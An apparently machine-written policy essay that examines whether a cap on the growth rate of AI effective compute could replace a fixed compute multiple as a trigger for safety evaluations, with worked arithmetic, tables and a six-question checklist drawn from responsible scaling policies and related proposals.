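A deployment lag slows progress most when AI contributes most to research. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might therefore accept one, since they would expect it to have little effect. A fixed cap on research compute instead slows progress immediately, but the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that most of the time gained comes while models are still relatively weak. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as similarly good or slightly better overall, and prefer to combine the two.

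Enforcing a wait requires auditors to decide what counts as using a model for AI research. If safety work is exempt, as it is under Anthropic's trial, they must also distinguish safety work from capabilities work. The AI Futures Project would prefer no exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or easy to game.

The group regards all these limits as substitutes for a direct limit on risk, which it would prefer. Under its ideal scheme, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government might allow at most a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could then advance faster when it was safe to do so. But these estimates depend on the assessors' judgement, and an incompetent or hostile government could abuse them more easily than a compute limit that applies equally to everyone.

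IFP, a US think tank, proposes conditional restrictions. The government would first set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. If companies crossed one, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers or building new applications. This avoids slowing down too early, but it works only if someone detects the crossing in time.

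### Legal authority and voluntary slowdowns

The AI Futures Project says the US government could require a slowdown today with little preparation, though it accepts that some measures may need approval from Congress. A commenter on the project's blog disputes the first claim because no existing US statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. Congress could pass one that does, but the commenter doubts it would act quickly enough.

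Holland & Knight warn that US antitrust law may treat a pacing agreement between competing companies as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so even a voluntary limit on perplexity might need government involvement.

A company can still slow down on its own. Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It is continuing smaller-scale research and says it will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by then.

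Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The article finds some evidence for the delay in the company's October share prospectus, which mentioned a postponement of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move a training run, but outsiders still cannot check how long the delay lasts or how much research continues during it.

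## Whether a rate cap makes the fixed multiple unnecessary

If developers complied with a rate cap, they would know in advance the most their models could improve in six months. They could then test on fixed dates and stop checking whether effective compute had risen fourfold. The cap would remove the main weakness of a calendar trigger, which is that nobody knows how much progress will happen between two dates.

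### The argument for dropping the multiple

Let r be the most that effective compute may grow in a year, as a factor, and let T be the time in years between full evaluations. Effective compute can then grow by at most r^T between evaluations. A compute trigger set at a multiple m never fires before the next scheduled evaluation if

r^T ≤ m

When this holds, the fixed multiple triggers no extra evaluations, and nobody has to argue about baselines or loss floors to decide when a test is due.

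The cap also limits the safety buffer a developer needs. With quarterly evaluations that take six weeks each, the buffer has to cover the growth in effective compute between the start of one evaluation and the result of the next. That growth is at most 1.7x under a cap of 4x a year, compared with 3.8x if effective compute grows 35x a year (own arithmetic).

The inequality is derived here. The closest published argument is in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note that proposes speed limits on AI development, under which a developer would work out how fast it could safely improve its AI with its current procedures and commit not to go faster. One reason Forethought gives is that faster progress may require more frequent evaluations, so a speed limit would keep an existing schedule adequate. The note doesn't claim that a developer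 could then do without a multiple. Its other reasons have little to do with test dates. For example, whistleblowers need time to speak up, and staff need time to notice risks that no test covers.

The same inequality can set the cap. If a developer can run one full evaluation every six months and accepts 4x growth in effective compute between evaluations, the cap is 16x a year (own arithmetic).

### Four caps and a 4x trigger

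The table shows how far effective compute could grow between evaluations under four caps, if growth is smooth (own calculations).

| Cap | Time to grow 4x | Growth in 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 orders of magnitude a year | 3 years | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| 4x a year | 12 months | 1.4x | 2.0x | 4.0x |
| 35x a year | 4.7 months | 2.4x | 5.9x | 35x |
| 4x every three months | 3 months | 4.0x | 16x | 256x |

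Under a cap of 4x a year, evaluating at least every 12 months makes the 4x trigger redundant. Quarterly evaluations are much stricter than the trigger, since they limit untested growth to 1.4x.

A cap of 35x a year would limit effective compute growth to Anthropic's estimate of the past average. The fixed multiple would still matter to a developer that tests every six months, because at that rate it would trigger an evaluation about six weeks before the scheduled date. If the developer tested quarterly, the scheduled evaluation would always come first.

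If the cap is 4x every three months, a quarterly schedule matches the trigger with no margin. If an evaluation came one month late, effective compute could grow 6.3x between evaluations (own arithmetic), slightly more than Anthropic's old sixfold buffer. On a six-month schedule, it could grow 16x.

Under the slowest cap, from *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a developer instead needs to repeat evaluations on a fixed schedule. A 4x trigger alone would leave models untested for three years, while their users found better tools and ways to prompt them. If the cap didn't count those gains, and they continued at 3x a year, Anthropic's guess for post-training, they would reach 27x before the trigger fired (own arithmetic).

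Anthropic's current policy has no fixed multiple, and a rate cap would have to be strict to replace one. If the company's Risk Reports come six months apart, effective compute can grow by no more than 16x a year if the untested gain is to stay within 4x. Since the evidence in a report may be seven months old when the next one appears, the safe limit is about 11x a year (own arithmetic). That is near the bottom of the 10x to 50x range that recent evidence supports, so most plausible growth rates would exceed the cap.

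### Growth that comes all at once

The table assumes the cap limits growth over every period, however short. A real cap could hardly do this, because models improve in steps. Under a strict limit of 4x a year, a training run that had just caught up with the developer's last model would need six months to double its effective compute, whereas the 90-day run described earlier does it in six days.

A workable cap would probably allow something like 4x in any twelve months and let the developer use the whole allowance in one run. If evaluations are no further apart than the period the cap covers, untested growth can then be as large as the full allowance, whatever the interval. This changes the results as follows (own arithmetic):

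- Under 4x in any twelve months, quarterly evaluations limit untested growth to 4x instead of 1.4x. The multiple still sets no tighter limit on size, but it can bring a test forward. If a run reaches 4x on day 22, a quarterly schedule that began with the run would leave the model untested for another ten weeks.
- Under 35x in any twelve months, even quarterly evaluations could miss the full 35x. The multiple is no longer redundant.

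An allowance that renews on a fixed date is even looser, because a developer could use one year's 4x in December and the next year's in January, growing 16x within weeks. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* also raises its ceiling once a calendar year, but two consecutive increases allow only 2.5x growth (own arithmetic).

One way to deal with steps in the cap is to require an evaluation at each one. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes that a regulator raise the cap on the size of training runs every 1 January and treat all models submitted by 30 June as if they had arrived together. Companies would register their plans beforehand, including what they expect the model to do and when they would halt training. If the regulator also refused to raise the cap until the evaluations were complete, untested growth could not exceed the size of the step, which would then serve as the fixed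 multiple.

Smaller steps would make each evaluation a better guide to the next model. But if effective compute grows 4x a year, even monthly steps are about 12 per cent each (own arithmetic), and a month is barely enough time for one thorough evaluation.

### Developers with room to catch up

A limit on the world's largest models does not stop a smaller developer from catching up to them quickly. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* sets a ceiling of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 2026. A developer whose largest model used 10²³ FLOP could train one with 63 times as much compute without exceeding that ceiling. With only a calendar trigger, the developer might not test the new model until training ended, whereas a 4x trigger would require two tests during training (own arithmetic).

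Other developers would already have tested models of that size, which is somewhat reassuring. However, their results provide little evidence about a model trained on different data, and a smaller company may also have weaker security.

Leading developers can have the same room to grow. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so if it next did the largest training run permitted, the jump from GPT-5 would be bigger than the annual cap suggests. The cap makes the fixed multiple unnecessary only if it limits each developer's growth relative to its own last fully evaluated model.

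### Growth that the cap does not count

Regulators would find it easiest to cap physical compute, but this would not limit improvements in algorithms and post-training. By Anthropic's estimates, these improvements together multiply effective compute by 8.4 a year. If physical compute were capped at 4x growth a year, effective compute would still grow about 34x (own arithmetic), and anyone who relied on the 4x figure to justify testing once a year would miss that much growth between tests.

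Even if physical compute were frozen, yearly evaluations would be too infrequent, because algorithmic gains of 8.4x a year would reach a 4x trigger in just under eight months (own arithmetic). Slower scaling would probably shrink those gains, because many of them depend on scale, so these growth figures are upper estimates as long as people do most of the research.

AI systems that do research could make effective compute grow faster. Forethought sets its danger threshold at an AI that makes software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. A developer that used to halve its compute requirements every year would then gain 8x in effective compute a year from better training algorithms alone. If post-training also sped up threefold, from 3x a year to 27x, the total would be 216x a year with no growth in physical compute. Quarterly evaluations would keep untested growth just below 4x, and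 six-monthly ones would allow about 15x (own arithmetic).

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a far higher forecast, with a median of about six orders of magnitude of effective compute growth from software in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. At that rate, effective compute grows fourfold in 37 days and 32-fold in a quarter (own arithmetic). This is one researcher's guess about a situation nobody has observed. If it is right, a hardware cap would do little to keep quarterly evaluations adequate that year, but a multiple defined in effective compute would at least register the change.

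A rate cap also doesn't account for the compute used to run a model, and neither does a fixed multiple of training compute. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models' success on its narrow cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the compute budget for each task. A model could therefore become more dangerous without any change in its training if someone spent more on running it, so evaluators should use budgets at least as large as an attacker could afford.

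#### Caps that try to count everything

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* mentions only major algorithmic innovations in its footprint, but minor ones can have a large combined effect. Nine improvements that each made training 1.17 times as efficient would together make it 4.1 times as efficient if their effects were independent (own arithmetic).

A commenter on the proposal suggested limiting the yearly rise in average scores on a basket of benchmarks instead, because scores also reflect fine-tuning and other gains. The commenter soon noted that this would give developers a reason to move into areas the basket didn't cover. This matters for safety testing because a model could stay within the limit and still improve quickly at, for example, a laboratory skill that none of the benchmarks measure. The proposal's author preferred to limit training compute directly and use the basket to adjust the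 limit.

### Measurement, breaches and exceptions

Unlike a FLOP count, effective compute can't be measured before a run starts. If a new method works better at full scale than the developer expected from small experiments, the developer may exceed the cap by accident. If evaluations are triggered only by the calendar, the model could then go unevaluated for months.

To comply with a rate cap, a developer has to keep measuring effective compute, preferably during the run, so keeping the fixed multiple as well adds almost no work. If the cap works, effective compute won't reach the multiple before the next scheduled evaluation. Reaching it early would mean that something has gone wrong with the cap, the measurement or the assumption of smooth growth, and a full evaluation is a sensible response in each case.

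A multiple kept as an alarm should be smaller than one used to set the schedule. A smooth cap of 4x a year permits about 1.4x growth between quarterly evaluations. An alarm at 4x would go off only if effective compute grew at a rate of 256x a year, while an alarm at 2x would go off at 16x a year (own arithmetic). If the cap lets a developer use its whole allowance in one run, the smaller alarm would also go off for some runs that complied, and the regulator would have to accept those extra tests.

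The alarm also needs to be partly independent of the cap. In the worked example of measuring a gap from two losses, the same two measurements gave estimates from 1.6x to 3.6x. A developer that used the lowest figure to show compliance would use it for the alarm too, so neither would reveal an underestimate. A second count in plain FLOP, which a cloud provider can check, would at least catch a developer that trained a much larger model than it had declared.

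#### When the limit no longer applies

A voluntary speed limit can lapse just when progress is fastest. Forethought would let a developer exceed its limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, and would also let it write a new policy with a higher limit. These exceptions are understandable, but developers would use them when racing each other. If an evaluation schedule had dropped its fixed multiple because of the speed limit, it would then have neither the multiple nor the limit.

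Level caps create a similar problem when they rise. Suppose a developer stays at a fixed level for a year while chips and methods improve enough to allow 12x, and then meets the condition for going further. Calendar evaluations during that year would have found little change in the base model. Once the cap rises, a 90-day run to 12x would pass 4x on day 30 (own arithmetic), and the next calendar evaluation could still be months away.

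### A multiple that acts as a rate cap

A rate cap can also come from the test schedule itself. If a developer may not scale more than 4x beyond the last model whose evaluation is complete, the length of evaluations limits how fast it can grow. With three-month evaluations, it can take at most four such steps a year, which limits annual growth to 4⁴, or 256x.

With a multiple of m and an evaluation that lasts D years, effective compute can grow by a factor of at most m^(1/D) a year. The table gives these limits, assuming training takes no time (own calculations).

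| Length of evaluation | 2x step | 4x step |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 256x a year | 65,536x a year |
| Three months | 16x a year | 256x a year |
| Six months | 4x a year | 16x a year |
| Twelve months | 2x a year | 4x a year |

Real limits would be lower, because training takes time too. If each 4x step needed a three-month run followed by a three-month evaluation, growth could not exceed 16x a year. Even without counting training time, three-month evaluations would cap growth at 4x a year only if each step were no larger than 1.4x (own arithmetic).

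The idea has a published basis in *RSPs are pauses done right*, a 2023 post about responsible scaling policies by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. He describes the central idea of these policies as evaluation-gated scaling, in which test results determine whether a developer may scale further. In the comments, he suggests running evaluations throughout the training of the next generation and strictly limiting how far it may exceed models already shown to be safe. He expects this to work as long as capabilities improve at least somewhat gradually, and sees trouble if they jump abruptly. He does not calculate the growth rate that such limits would imply.

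Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* gated scaling on results, but it let training continue during a test. It required a pause only if the model set off an alarm for which safeguards were not ready. What came next depended on the analysis:

- If the alarm had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new evaluations and update the policy before it resumed training.
- If the model was close to the next danger level, training would wait until the company had defined the next safety level and put that level's containment measures in place.
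- If the model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock down access to the weights, consider deleting them, and revise the policy, for example by testing more often.

<br>

The policy fixed how much effective compute could grow between tests but not how fast, so a developer whose models kept passing could grow at any speed. Vaniver (2023), in *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, nevertheless describes the approach as scaling "at a particular rate" to reduce the chance that a capability appears suddenly, and doubts that the rate is low enough. The same doubt applies to the size of the gap between tests, and so to the argument that a rate cap makes the fixed multiple unnecessary. If 4x is too large a gap, a cap that keeps growth within 4x is also too loose.

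A commenter suggested safety buffers for models whose danger level is unclear before testing. Vaniver replied that buffers help but are not a good solution. For example, researchers might see a 10 per cent chance that tests will place a model in a more dangerous category after the next 4x step, and it isn't obvious whether they should go ahead. A smaller step would at least make the decision less risky. With three-month evaluations, moving from 4x to 2x steps near a threshold also lowers the implied cap from 256x a year to 16x.

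Unlike a fixed rate cap, a gate adjusts to the difficulty of testing. If evaluations take longer as models become more capable, scaling slows without a new law. But the developer can also scale faster by testing faster. Outside testers have had as little as three working days with a model, and a gate that accepted such a test would barely limit growth. An effective gate would need a minimum standard for a complete evaluation, and someone other than the developer to confirm that the test met it.

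### What to ask before dropping the multiple

Someone who wants to rely on a rate cap and test by the calendar alone should check six things about the cap:

1. **Is the permitted growth between completed evaluations no larger than the multiple?** Count from one set of results to the next, including likely delays. If it is larger, shorten the interval or keep the multiple.
2. **Does the cap limit growth within the test interval, as well as over a year?** If not, keep the multiple for training runs, so that a large run gets an evaluation before it ends.
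3. **Does it limit each developer relative to its own last fully evaluated model?** If it only sets a common ceiling, keep the multiple for every developer with room below it.
4. **Does it count algorithms, data and post-training?** If not, keep a multiple of effective compute that includes them, and test after any major change of method.
5. **Would someone outside the company detect a breach before the next evaluation?** If not, keep a smaller multiple as an alarm, with a separate count in FLOP.
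6. **Will the cap stay in force until the next evaluation, without exceptions?** If it may lapse or rise, write the multiple into the policy now, so that it applies from the day the limit changes.

If all six answers are yes, the calendar is enough to set the schedule.
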